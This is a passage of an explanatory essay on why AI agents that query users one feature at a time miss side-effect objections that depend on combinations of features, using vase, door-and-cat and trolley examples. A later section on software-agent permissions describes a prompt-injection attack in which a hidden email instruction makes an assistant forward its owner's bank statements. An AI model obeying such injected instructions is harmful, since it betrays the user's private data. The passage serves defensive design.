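# Finding objections that depend on several features at once

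## How a combined objection defeats one-feature questions

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that isn't part of its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could penalize breaking that vase, but the robot might ruin many other things in the room, and nobody will list them all.

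Researchers therefore look for a more general side-effect penalty, which reduces an agent's reward when it disturbs things unnecessarily. A designer can write the penalty as a formula, for instance by measuring how much a room differs from how it would be if the robot had stood still. Amodei and colleagues also suggested having the agent learn the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents doing favours that could hurt an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% compared with 77.5%.

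Whether a change is harmful often depends on what somebody cares about, which an agent can't learn by observing its surroundings. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) lists users' preferences as one reason agents don't know their side effects in advance. So the agent may have to ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a method for asking in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). They reasoned that users lack the time, patience or foresight to mention everything, and may wrongly assume that the agent already knows, for example, the value of vases.

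The agent describes what it is asking about in terms of features, which are yes-or-no properties such as "broken" or "owned". A case specifies whether each feature is present or absent, and a person can give a verdict on it, either "fine" or "I object". The simplest kind of question, a one-feature question, changes one feature of a starting case and asks whether the verdict changes. The agent could use such questions to test breakage, value and ownership separately, then assign a penalty to each feature that draws an objection.

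People's objections often depend on several features together. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a cleaning robot that should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone, because the phone might belong to someone. People don't object to throwing things away or to things having owners, but they do object to the robot throwing away something that belongs to someone.

### Eight vases

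Suppose one person's view of vases is "object if the vase is broken AND valuable AND owned". The three features give eight cases.

| Broken | Valuable | Owned | The case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | A cheap vase put out as rubbish, intact | fine |
| yes | no | no | A cheap vase put out as rubbish, smashed | fine |
| no | yes | no | A fine vase with no owner, intact | fine |
| no | no | yes | Somebody's cheap vase, intact | fine |
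| yes | yes | no | A fine vase with no owner, smashed | fine |
| yes | no | yes | Somebody's cheap vase, smashed | fine |
| no | yes | yes | Somebody's fine vase, intact | fine |
| yes | yes | yes | Somebody's fine vase, smashed | object |

Many people would disagree with some of these verdicts. For example, an owner's death without heirs hardly makes it fine to smash a masterpiece. The table shows one person's rule, and the agent's job is to recover it.

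A conjunction is a set of features that together raise the objection but would not if any one of them were missing. Its size is the number of features in it. Here there is one conjunction, of size three. A combined objection is one that depends on a conjunction of two or more features.

Suppose the agent starts from the harmless case at the top of the table, where none of the features is present, and asks about adding one feature at a time. It asks about smashing the worthless, ownerless vase, then about an intact vase that is valuable, and then about an intact vase that has an owner. The person truthfully answers "no change" each time, so the agent gives each feature a penalty of zero. Later, it knocks over a valuable vase that belongs to someone because the vase is on its shortest route.

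Even with honest answers to those questions, the agent could not have worked out the person's rule. It has heard four verdicts, counting the starting case. If adding features can create this person's objections but never remove them, nine rules still fit those verdicts: "never object", the true rule, and seven others under which the person objects to at least one pair of features.

The agent can ask the same kind of questions but start from the bottom of the table, where somebody's fine vase is broken. It asks whether the person would still object if the vase had survived, if it had been a cheap one, or if it had belonged to nobody. The person would not object in any of these cases, so the agent learns that the objection depends on all three features. Under the same assumption about adding features, these four verdicts settle the whole table, because every remaining case has fewer features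 than one the person has already accepted.

An agent is likely to start from the room it is in, which may already contain an intact vase that is valuable and owned. Adding "broken" changes the verdict to "object", but removing "valuable" or "owned" changes nothing, because there is no objection yet. Breakage therefore looks like the only feature that matters, and the agent penalizes smashing a vase from the rubbish heap as heavily as smashing an heirloom.

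Statisticians have a name for what defeats the agent. There is an interaction when the effect of one feature on the outcome depends on the value of another. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a chapter of course notes on experimental design, gives an example with corn. Extra fertilizer raises the yield of a basic variety from 10 to 12 and that of an improved variety from 14 to 18, so the fertilizer is worth 2 with one variety and 4 with the other. For two features X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, the notes write

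Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₁X₂

and the interaction is β₃, which for the corn comes to 18 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 2. A farmer who started from basic corn with little fertilizer and varied one factor at a time (the practice that R. A. Fisher argued against) would measure gains of 2 and 4, predict 16 for the two together, and be wrong by 2.

Being wrong by 2 is mild. The farmer at least finds out that both variety and fertilizer matter, and would have reason to try them together. Write the vase rule in the same way, with 1 for "object", and it is simply

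verdict = broken × valuable × owned.

The expression's only term is the product of all three features, with no constant and no terms for single features or pairs. That product is zero unless all three features are present, so adding one or even two of them to the harmless starting case gives no sign of an objection.

### What one added or removed feature can reveal

The vase rule is monotone, meaning that adding a feature can create an objection but never remove one. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2014) starts from a standard fact about such rules, which is that each reduces to a unique list of conjunctions. A conjunction holds in a case when all its features are present, and the person objects exactly when at least one conjunction on the list holds. The list for the vase rule has a single entry.

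Let S be the set of features present in the starting case.

Suppose the person does not object to S, and the agent adds a feature i that S lacks. The person then objects if and only if S contained every member of some conjunction except i. If S contained all of a conjunction C except i, adding i completes C, so the person objects. Conversely, if the person objects after i is added, some conjunction C must now hold. C did not hold before, because the person did not object to S, so S lacked at least one member of C. Since only i was added, i must be the only member that was missing.

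Suppose instead that the person objects to S, and the agent removes a feature i that S has. The person stops objecting if and only if every conjunction that held in S contains i. This is because the conjunctions that still hold after the removal are exactly those that held in S and do not contain i, and the person objects if and only if at least one conjunction holds.

So adding one feature at a time to an empty starting case finds only conjunctions of size one. Starting from a fuller case helps only when a conjunction is missing a single feature, and then we learn only the missing feature, not the ones already present. This is why the agent beside the intact heirloom blamed breakage alone. Removing one feature at a time finds the features shared by all the conjunctions that hold in the starting case. If only one conjunction holds, removals find all of its features.

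Interpretability researchers have found the same asymmetry in language models. In activation patching, they run a model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copy internal activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that if the output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupt, whereas corrupting either one in the clean run has an effect. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one has an effect and corrupting one does not. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference to tell the two kinds of structure apart by comparing what each procedure finds. Restoring a component corresponds exactly to adding a feature in questions to a person, and corrupting a component corresponds to removing a feature.

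*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also describes a mistake that a greedy search can make. The search restores A, sees no change, concludes that A is irrelevant and leaves it restored. When it then restores B, the output recovers, and the search attributes the recovery to B alone. An agent can make the same mistake when asking a person about a vase. It adds "broken", and the person doesn't object. It keeps "broken" and adds "valuable", and the person still doesn't object. When it adds "owned", the person objects, so the agent concludes that the person minds ownership. If it had added "broken" or "valuable" last, it would have blamed that feature instead.

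### When several conjunctions hold at once

If a person objects to only one combination of features, the agent can find that combination by starting with something the person objects to and removing features. This may not work for a person with more than one reason to object, because the reasons can overlap.

Add a fourth feature, "shards in a walkway", and suppose the person's rule is

(broken AND valuable AND owned) OR (broken AND shards in a walkway).

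The person minds losing a fine vase, and separately minds anyone stepping on broken china, no matter who owned it or what it cost. An investigator can start from the case with all four features present and remove them one at a time.

| Feature removed | Conjunction that still holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| broken | none | fine |
| valuable | broken AND shards in a walkway | object |
| owned | broken AND shards in a walkway | object |
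| shards in a walkway | broken AND valuable AND owned | object |

"Broken" is the only feature whose removal clears the objection. This follows from the removal result, because no other feature appears in both conjunctions. The agent concludes that value, ownership and walkways are irrelevant, and it penalises all breakage.

The person objects to five of the eight cases in which the vase is broken. In the other three, the smashed vase is out of everyone's way and is worthless, ownerless, or both. The agent will go to needless trouble to avoid those three, which could make it useless for clearing out a shed, but it will not miss an objection. This is because every conjunction that held in the starting case contains the common features, so any objectionable case that the agent could reach by removing features must contain them too. As long as there is at least one common feature, penalizing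 the common features errs towards caution in the cases reached this way. Questions that add one feature to a harmless case err the other way and leave real objections without a penalty.

English law has a provision like this. In the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, the first subsection of "Destroying or damaging property" makes it an offence to destroy or damage another person's property, intentionally or recklessly, without lawful excuse. The next subsection covers damage to any property, including the person's own, if the person intends to endanger someone's life by it or is reckless about doing so. If an act meets both descriptions, removing either the other owner or the danger to life still leaves an offence. Someone who knew the law only through questions that remove one feature at a time would think it simply forbids damage.

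Removing one feature at a time finds nothing when no feature is common to all the conjunctions. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier rule that returns 1 when at least two of three features are present. A tenant might follow the same rule, putting up with any one of noise, dust and a blocked doorway but objecting to two or more. If the flat has none of these nuisances, the tenant will still accept it after any one is added. If it has all three, taking any one away leaves two, and the tenant still objects. None of the six one-feature questions changes the tenant's answer, even though the tenant objects in four of the eight possible cases.

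Huang and colleagues call a feature "necessary" if it belongs to every minimal set of features that guarantees the classifier's output, and "relevant" if it belongs to at least one. They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when fixing all the other features does not guarantee the output. For a monotone rule and a feature that is present, checking this is the same as asking the removal question. The agent needs to find the relevant features, but removing features one at a time identifies only the necessary ones. In the example of the tenant's flat with all three nuisances, each nuisance is relevant but none is necessary.

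Removing features in groups can reveal those that single removals miss. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes minimal sets of features whose members must all change before the decision does. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a result that every relevant feature belongs to at least one such set. For the walkway rule, the sets are "broken" on its own, "valuable" together with "shards in a walkway", and "owned" together with "shards in a walkway". An agent that tried removing pairs would therefore find all four features. It could also start from a case with no shards in the walkway, where single removals recover the full conjunction about the fine vase.

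To test features by removing them one at a time, an agent must start from a case the person objects to. Under a monotone rule, a person who objects to anything at all objects to the case with every feature present, so that case is always easy to name. But it is also the worst starting case for single removals. Every conjunction holds in it, so it has the fewest features shared by all the conjunctions that hold, and only removing a shared feature ends the objection.

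### Exceptions

Everything proved so far needs the rule to be monotone, and ordinary objections often aren't. Suppose the owner was sick of the vase and told the robot to go ahead. The vase is broken, valuable and owned, and nobody minds. A feature whose presence removes an objection is an exception, and the owner's consent is about as plain an example as there is. The rule becomes

broken AND valuable AND owned AND NOT consent.

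The *Criminal Damage Act 1971* has its own exception in the words "without lawful excuse", which stand in both of the offences described above.

The case with every feature present is a poor starting point when one of those features, such as consent, removes the objection. Here, the answer for the case with all four features is "fine". An agent that assumed the rule was monotone would conclude that every case with fewer features is fine too. It would clear all sixteen cases on the basis of one answer, and would assign no penalty to smashing an heirloom without the owner's consent. One more question would have exposed the mistake, because removing consent from the full case makes an objection appear, and removing a feature can never do that under a monotone rule.

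Starting from the broken heirloom without consent works better, though not perfectly. Removing features identifies "broken", "valuable" and "owned" as before, but it cannot identify consent, which is already absent. An agent that only removes features will refuse to break the vase for an owner who wants it gone. It must also try adding the absent features, even though the case is already objectionable and, under a monotone rule, adding features would waste a question.

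*On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions* (Bshouty, 2025) measures how far a rule is from monotone. A rule is d-monotone if, starting from "fine", adding features one at a time in any order changes the verdict at most d times. A monotone rule changes its verdict at most once. The vase rule with consent can change its verdict twice, to "object" when the last of its three conditions is met and back to "fine" when the owner gives permission.

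Some of this is only a matter of wording. Replacing the feature "consent" with "no consent" turns the rule into "broken AND valuable AND owned AND no consent", which is monotone with a conjunction of size four, so the results on adding and removing features apply again. This works for any feature that always shifts the verdict in the same direction, provided the agent knows that direction before it chooses the wording. It fails for a feature that can shift the verdict either way. For example, gluing the pieces back together might satisfy the owner of a household vase but be an archaeologist's entire complaint about a pot that was excavated in fragments. Neither "glued" nor "not glued" makes a rule that covers both cases monotone.

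## What existing methods ask about side effects, and what they assume

An agent that learns from people's answers can miss an objection to a combination of features because it never asks about the combination, or because it receives the objection but has no way to represent it. Existing methods differ in both respects, and some that can represent combinations still rely on someone else to point them out.

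### Sorting features into free and locked

In Zhang and colleagues' method, a robot has a model of how its surroundings work but no information about which changes its user would mind. The surroundings are described by features such as the state of a door, the cleanliness of a carpet and the position of a box. The method considers only whether the robot changes each feature from its initial value, so "door opened" and "carpet dirtied" are yes-or-no features like "broken".

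The robot sorts these features into three groups. It may change the free features, such as its own location, and must never change the locked ones. The remaining features are unknown to the robot, but to the user each one is either free or locked.

Until it hears otherwise, the robot treats unknown features as locked. It looks for the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature has changed. Zhang and colleagues compute this "safely-optimal policy" with a linear program. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and it maximizes

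Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the reward for that action. One constraint keeps the visits consistent with how the world moves. Another makes the policy safe by setting x(s, a) to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and the shorter ones also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. The robot works out which features could ever affect its choice of route, and ignores another box and another door that no optimal plan would touch.

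It may then interrupt the user once, with a question about at most k features, and the user says whether each of them is free. Let Q be the set of features in the question and C the set of features that really are free. Afterwards the robot may change the unknown features that are in both sets, and u(Q, C) is the value of the best policy open to it. The robot chooses

Q* = argmin over Q of max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

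where Q′ is any other question of the same size. The bracket is the regret of having asked Q when Q′ would have been more useful.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot has a safe plan worth 2, a route over the carpet worth 10, and a route through the door worth 6, and may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst outcome is that the carpet is locked and the door was free, so it gets 2 when it could have had 6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst outcome is that the door is locked and the carpet was free, so it gets 2 when it could have had 10, a regret of 8. It therefore asks about the carpet, which has the smaller worst-case regret.

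Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot preferred to walk on carpet but was not told which carpets it could dirty. The left column and top row had no carpets, so a safe route always existed. Their algorithm found a minimax-regret question every time. Where they also ran an exhaustive search, the algorithm matched its results in less time. The algorithm's advantage over the other methods was greatest when it could ask about four of ten relevant features.

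These results concern how efficiently the robot chooses its questions. The worst case is taken over every way of dividing the carpets into free and locked, which excludes a user who would tolerate one dirty carpet but object to three.

### Two doors and a cat

For most of the paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that the features' "changeabilities" are independent, meaning that the robot can't learn about one feature from an answer about another. The assumption fails if a user feels the same way about every box, but this isn't dangerous, because the robot would only ask more questions than it needed to.

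Sorting features into free and locked requires the stronger assumption that whether the user minds one change never depends on what else has changed. Under this assumption, the user objects exactly when at least one locked feature has changed. Every conjunction behind the user's objections therefore has size one, and the robot cannot represent an objection that arises only when several features change together.

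Zhang and colleagues recognize that real permissions can be more complicated. They give the example of a user who might allow interior doors to stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed. The following illustration is invented but builds on their example.

A robot is carrying shopping from a van, through the front door and the hall, to the living room, where a cat is asleep. The work goes faster if both doors stay open. Whether the owner objects depends on the state of both doors.

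| Living-room door | Front door | What the cat can do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut | shut | stay in the living room | fine |
| open | shut | wander into the hall | fine |
| shut | open | stay in the living room | fine |
| open | open | escape into the street | object |

While both doors are shut, the robot asks whether it may leave the living-room door open. The owner sees that the front door is shut and says yes. The robot then asks about the front door, and the owner, who can see that the cat is shut in the living room, says yes again. The robot now counts both doors as free, so its linear program no longer excludes states based on whether either door is open. The fastest plan is to leave both open, so the robot does that and the cat escapes.

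The function f(S) is 1 if the owner objects to a set of changes S, and 0 otherwise. Change a is opening the living-room door, and change b is opening the front door. If the owner's preferences were a list of locked features, f({a}) = 0 and f({b}) = 0 would mean that neither door was on the list, so f({a, b}) would also be 0. For this owner, f({a}) and f({b}) are both 0, but f({a, b}) is 1. The safety guarantee fails because it relies on separate approvals implying approval of the union.

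No other way of sorting the doors matches the owner's view either. If both are free, the robot may let the cat out, and if either is locked, the robot loses a permission the owner would have been happy to give. The robot would instead have to ask the owner to approve all its planned changes as a set.

Zhang and colleagues designed the method for users who lack the time or foresight to specify everything, and a question about one door gives such a user little reason to imagine the other one open. A defender of the method could still reply that the owner answered carelessly. A free feature is one the robot may change whatever else happens, so an owner who understood this would have called at least one door locked. That would have kept the cat safe, though some trips would have been slower. A single question that named both doors might also have reminded the owner about the cat.

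### Safe simplifications

Near the end of the paper, Zhang and colleagues consider conditional permissions. For example, the robot may open a door provided that it has closed it again by the end of the task. They call a feature like this door "revertible". The robot then has more to ask, because permission to open a door is different from permission to leave it open.

They compared the minimax-regret method with a heuristic that builds its question greedily, adding whichever features most reduce the worst-case regret. The heuristic asks whether the door is locked and whether it is revertible, because the answers might allow the door to be left open. The minimax-regret method asks about the door and the carpet. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so knowing whether the carpet is locked is more useful.

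To allow for every possible dependence, the robot may have to plan for every subset of the relevant combinations of feature values, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as there are states. The number of subsets grows quickly. With three doors, there are 8 possible users if each door is simply free or locked, but 2⁷ = 128 if a user can accept or reject each of the seven ways of opening at least one door.

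Zhang and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem safely, for instance by treating a door as revertible even if the user would sometimes let the robot leave it open. In the house with the cat, the robot could treat the front door as locked regardless of the living-room door. It would then forgo some changes the owner would allow, but never make one the owner wouldn't. They also suggest using correlations, so that if the user feels the same about all the boxes, the robot needs to ask about only one.

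They point out that shortcuts in choosing questions can't make the robot unsafe, because safety depends on the policy it finally carries out. This holds if the constraints on that policy describe the user's objections correctly. In the two-door example, no constraint forbids opening both doors. To simplify safely, a designer must already suspect that the doors interact.

### When the robot has no safe plan

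The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that has no such plan, because every route to its goal changes some feature that it doesn't know it may change. The robot asks about one feature at a time and has an estimate of the probability that each one is free to change. It tries to ask as few questions as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

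They treat this as a pair of set-cover problems, in which the aim is to choose a few items so that every set on a list contains at least one of them. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. No safe route exists if the locked features include at least one from each of the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A safe route exists if the free features include 1 and at least one of 2 and 3. A question is therefore useful if both possible answers would cover many of the remaining sets.

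Suppose the probability of being free is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. The best plan is to ask about feature 1. Half the time it is locked, both routes fail, and the robot stops after one question. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and then about feature 3 if 2 is locked. The expected number of questions is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7.

A robot could instead pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. It would then start with feature 2 or 3 and need 2.24 questions on average. It does worse because it puts off asking about the one feature that could rule out both routes.

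A route is safe here only if every feature it changes is free. This rule combines permissions, but a change to any single locked feature is enough for the user to object. If features 1 and 2 were the two doors in the house with the cat, the robot would be told "yes" twice, conclude that it had a safe route, and stop asking. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues repeat the assumption that the features are independent and leave removing it to future work.

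Side-effect researchers have seldom treated dependence on combinations as a separate category. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey that covers both methods, classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and whether the agent can avoid them. None of the seven is whether an effect is objectionable only in combination with others. The survey raises "combination of side effects" as an open question, but uses the phrase to mean that different parts of a system may cause different problems.

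### From permissions to penalties

Replacing yes-or-no permissions with numerical penalties does not by itself solve the problem. Many methods use a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s).

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this form for a robot that identifies which features its earlier lessons left unclear, then asks questions that direct a person's attention to them. Suppose the features are "living-room door open" and "front door open". If the owner approves of opening each door alone, both features get a weight of zero, so leaving both doors open carries no penalty. A designer could add "both doors open" as a third feature with its own weight, but would have to think of the combination first.

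Robot researchers also have good reasons for changing one thing at a time. When a person physically corrects a robot's movement, the correction changes many features at once, and the robot can't tell which of them the person cared about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) avoids this by letting the person move objects in the scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction. But what the robot learns may hold only for that scene. Opening the front door while the living-room door is shut also changes only one thing, and it led the robot to the wrong conclusion about the cat.

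### Asking about whole situations

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the agent asks about a complete situation, meaning a particular action in a particular state. It can ask a person to approve the action, rate its severity, correct it, rank it against another or demonstrate a safe one. It can also use data on where the person looks. The method, adaptive feedback selection, chooses which states to ask about and which kind of feedback to request.

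The agent groups states with similar features into clusters. It takes at least one state from each cluster, and more from those where recent answers differed most from its predictions. When choosing a kind of feedback, the agent considers how likely the person is to give that feedback, how much effort giving it takes, and how well the agent has learned from it before. It also gives a bonus to kinds of feedback it has rarely tried.

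The agent then trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict whether an action causes no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. The experiments used penalties of 0, 5 and 10 for these categories. A decision tree can test one feature and then another, so a random forest can represent an objection that depends on several features at once. Whether it learns that objection depends on which situations people have judged.

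A weighted sum of features could pass two of the apparent tests of feature combinations in Anand and Saisubramanian's simulated worlds without representing any interaction. In one world, driving over grass is a mild side effect and driving over grass with a puddle is a severe one. There are no puddles on concrete, so 5 × grass + 5 × puddle gives the right penalty everywhere. In the other, breaking a vase is severe on a hard floor and mild on a carpet. Every carpeted state has a vase, so 10 × vase − 5 × carpet also gives the right penalty everywhere.

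In a third, more demanding world, a robot causes a side effect if it pushes an unwrapped box through a hazard zone, which it can prevent by wrapping the box first. The rule is "box AND hazard zone AND NOT wrapped", a conjunction with an exception. A weighted sum can't reproduce this rule. An unwrapped box on ordinary floor and an empty hazard zone are both harmless, so "box" and "hazard zone" would each need a weight of zero, and their sum would be zero even for an unwrapped box in a hazard zone.

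Across the test worlds, adaptive feedback selection did about as well as the alternatives or better. But Anand and Saisubramanian gave the random forest only two or three features in each of the grass, vase and box worlds, so a few clusters could cover most of the feature combinations that occurred. They also simulated people's feedback and assumed it was accurate.

With many more features, a cluster could contain a rare combination that the agent never asks about. This agent begins by assuming that all its actions are harmless, so it may well leave that combination without a penalty. The agent of Zhang and colleagues instead treats every unknown feature as locked.

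### Calibrated features

Sometimes a person can tell the agent which feature depends on its surroundings. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) use the example of a robot arm working near a kitchen stove. When the stove is off, the arm can pass directly over it, but the arm should keep further away as the stove heats up. They argue that the person's underlying preference for safety stays the same, and that the heat changes how much the distance matters.

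The method starts with an ordinary feature φ(s), such as the arm's distance from the stove in state s, scaled to between 0 and 1. A small neural network takes this number and the whole state and outputs a calibrated feature φ′(s). φ′ should be the same at every distance when the stove is off, and should increase with distance when the stove is hot. The reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features, so φ′ itself contains the interaction between heat and distance.

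The network receives the whole state, so it can in principle represent an interaction among any number of features. For example, a calibrated version of "broken" could count a vase as broken only when it is also valuable and owned.

To train the network, the robot asks contextual feature questions. It shows the person two states, names one feature and asks which state respects that feature better. The person can choose either state or call them equal. If the feature is distance from the laptop, a person would prefer an empty mug near the laptop to a full one. If the feature is distance from the stove and the stove is off in both states, the person should call the states equal, however near the arm is to the stove.

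The robot models the probability that a person picks s₁ over s₂ as

P = exp φ′(s₁) / [exp φ′(s₁) + exp φ′(s₂)].

Let y be 1 if the person picks s₁, 0 if the person picks s₂, and ½ if the person calls them equal. The loss for that answer is

ℓ = −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P).

When the answer is "equal", the loss is lowest at P = ½, where φ′ is the same in both states. It is then about 0.69. If the network had given the two states values of 1 and 0, the loss would be about 0.81, so training would push the values closer together. The loss for all N answers is

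L = (1/N) [λ × (sum of ℓ over "equal" answers) + (sum of ℓ over the others)],

and in the experiments λ was 10. The "equal" answers get this extra weight because they show where a feature has stopped mattering. A combined objection needs both kinds of answer: "equal" while part of the conjunction is missing, and a clear choice once it is complete.

#### Results with simulated users

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. They gave the robot 100 comparisons for each calibrated feature, and it then learned the reward from ordinary questions about which of two states the user preferred. The baselines, most of which learned from many tasks at once, received the same total number of comparisons in advance. The researchers report that their method matched the baselines' accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions.

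With only 5 or 10 preference questions, the method predicted simulated users' choices up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline (80.2% correct, compared with 65.3%). These large gains came from tests in which only one feature depended on context and the robot knew which one, so all the contextual questions could be about that feature. When all three features depended on context, the lead was about 4 to 10 points, so part of the larger gain probably came from knowing which feature to ask about.

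In the simulations, the robot failed to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off or the cup is empty, although its network could represent that rule. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute the failure to random sampling, which can miss important regions of a continuous space. The stove's heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so the questions would almost never have included a stove that was completely off.

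#### Results with people

Twelve people then taught a simulated robot their own preferences about its distance from a person and from a stove. After practising, each answered 100 questions about each feature. They then inspected four versions of the feature: the original, and versions that had learned from 25, 50 and 100 of their answers. They rated each version from 4 to 28 on how well it captured their preferences. The average rating rose from 12.3 for the original to 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100.

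People can evidently answer these questions, and most of the benefit came from the first 50. The ratings are people's own impressions, though. Each person had written a sentence or two about the preference beforehand, but the researchers had no exact definition to measure the robot's accuracy against.

The method does not require anyone to list which parts of the surroundings matter, because the network learns that from the whole state. But the single-feature experiments assume that a person can say which feature depends on context. If asked about each door separately, the cat's owner might say that neither depends on context. The robot would then leave both features as they were and miss the interaction.

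The experiments also tested only one contextual influence per feature, such as heat for distance from the stove. The method allows more, but the researchers directed participants towards one so they could display the results. One participant wanted the arm further from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand", which adds a second influence. The display varied only the heat, so the participant could not check whether the robot had learned about the spatula.

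### Permission rules for software agents

Developers of software agents, which act through tools such as email and file access, already use rules that forbid only a combination of properties. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* addresses prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in something an agent reads take control of it. Under the rule, an agent may have any two of three properties in one session, but not all three. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists these properties as processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally.

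An assistant with all three properties could open a stranger's email, find an instruction to forward its owner's bank statements, and obey it. If the assistant lacked any one of them, this attack would fail. The rule has the same form as the vase rule, so questions that add one property at a time to a harmless agent would miss it.

Other rules require several conditions before they allow something. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks a tool that changes records until every prerequisite in the policy holds, including the user's consent where the policy requires it. Suppose a shop gives a refund only if the customer has proved their identity and the order is recent. The shop refuses if either condition is missing, so asking about one feature at a time, starting from an allowed refund, finds both conditions. A designer therefore needs to know whether "AND" joins the reasons for objecting or the conditions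 for permission.

A combination can also build up over several steps. If an agent reads a private file and then emails its contents, a rule that checks each step alone might miss the connection and allow both. In *Agentao* (2026), the decision to allow an action, refuse it or ask the user depends on the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy together. *Sapien* (2026) criticizes the policy language of an earlier system, Progent, because it can restrict only individual tool calls. In *Sapien*, a language model writes a new policy for each task, since sending money may be right for one task and wrong for another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the conditions for permission can change while an agent is working.

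Systems like these can enforce a combined objection once it is in the policy, but someone has to discover it first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between approving actions themselves and relying on an automatic reviewer that they can't inspect or control well. Users who approve actions one by one can miss an objection to the combination, as they can when approving doors one by one.

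Asking users to write the policy may not help either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. User-written policies blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. One reason could be that users overlooked combinations of features, but the comparison doesn't test this.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) instead showed people short scenarios that varied many factors, and used their decisions to predict later ones. A scenario can combine several conditions, so a person can object to a combination they hadn't thought of beforehand, as long as one of the scenarios contains it.

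## Judging whether combined objections are likely

Finding combined objections takes more questions than testing features one at a time. Before asking the extra questions, a designer needs some idea of whether people's objections to an agent's side effects are likely to be combined, and how many features they might involve. Psychologists have shown that some moral judgments depend on combinations of features, and software engineers have recorded how many conditions it takes to make a program fail.

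### Personal force and intention

The best-studied combination comes from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people accept diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. But most reject pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it, even though this also kills one person and saves five.

One difference is intention. The person on the side track dies as a by-product of the rescue, but whoever pushes the person off the footbridge uses that person's body to stop the trolley. Another difference is personal force, which *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) defines as the agent's muscles producing the force that acts directly on the victim. Pushing someone with a pole therefore involves personal force, but dropping them through a trapdoor doesn't, because the force comes from gravity.

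In the first experiment, each participant read one of four versions of the footbridge case and rated on a nine-point scale how acceptable it was for a bystander, Joe, to sacrifice the victim. Joe either pushed the victim by hand, pushed with a pole, opened a trapdoor with a switch beside the victim, or opened it with a switch far away. Placing the switch farther away made no significant difference, and neither did using a pole instead of hands. But participants rated pushing with a pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch, by 0.40 standard deviations (p = .006).

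In a separate experiment, 91 people judged cases in which someone has to get a passenger off an overloaded speedboat to save five swimmers. On a scale where 1 meant "forbidden" and 4 meant "permissible", pushing the passenger by hand averaged 2.28 and pushing with an oar 2.33. Accelerating so that the passenger fell off averaged 3.3.

Joe intended the harm in all four footbridge cases, so the first experiment could not show whether personal force matters when the harm is a by-product. Greene and colleagues therefore gave each of 366 people one of four new cases, which covered every combination of personal force and intention.

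| What Joe does | Personal force | Harm intended | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverts the trolley towards a heavy weight, killing a person in front of it | no | no | no significant difference from the next two |
| Diverts the trolley towards a person, whose body stops it | no | yes | no significant difference |
| Runs to a switch and knocks a person off a narrow footbridge on the way | yes | no | no significant difference |
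| Pushes the person off the footbridge to get to the switch | yes | yes | lower than each of the others |

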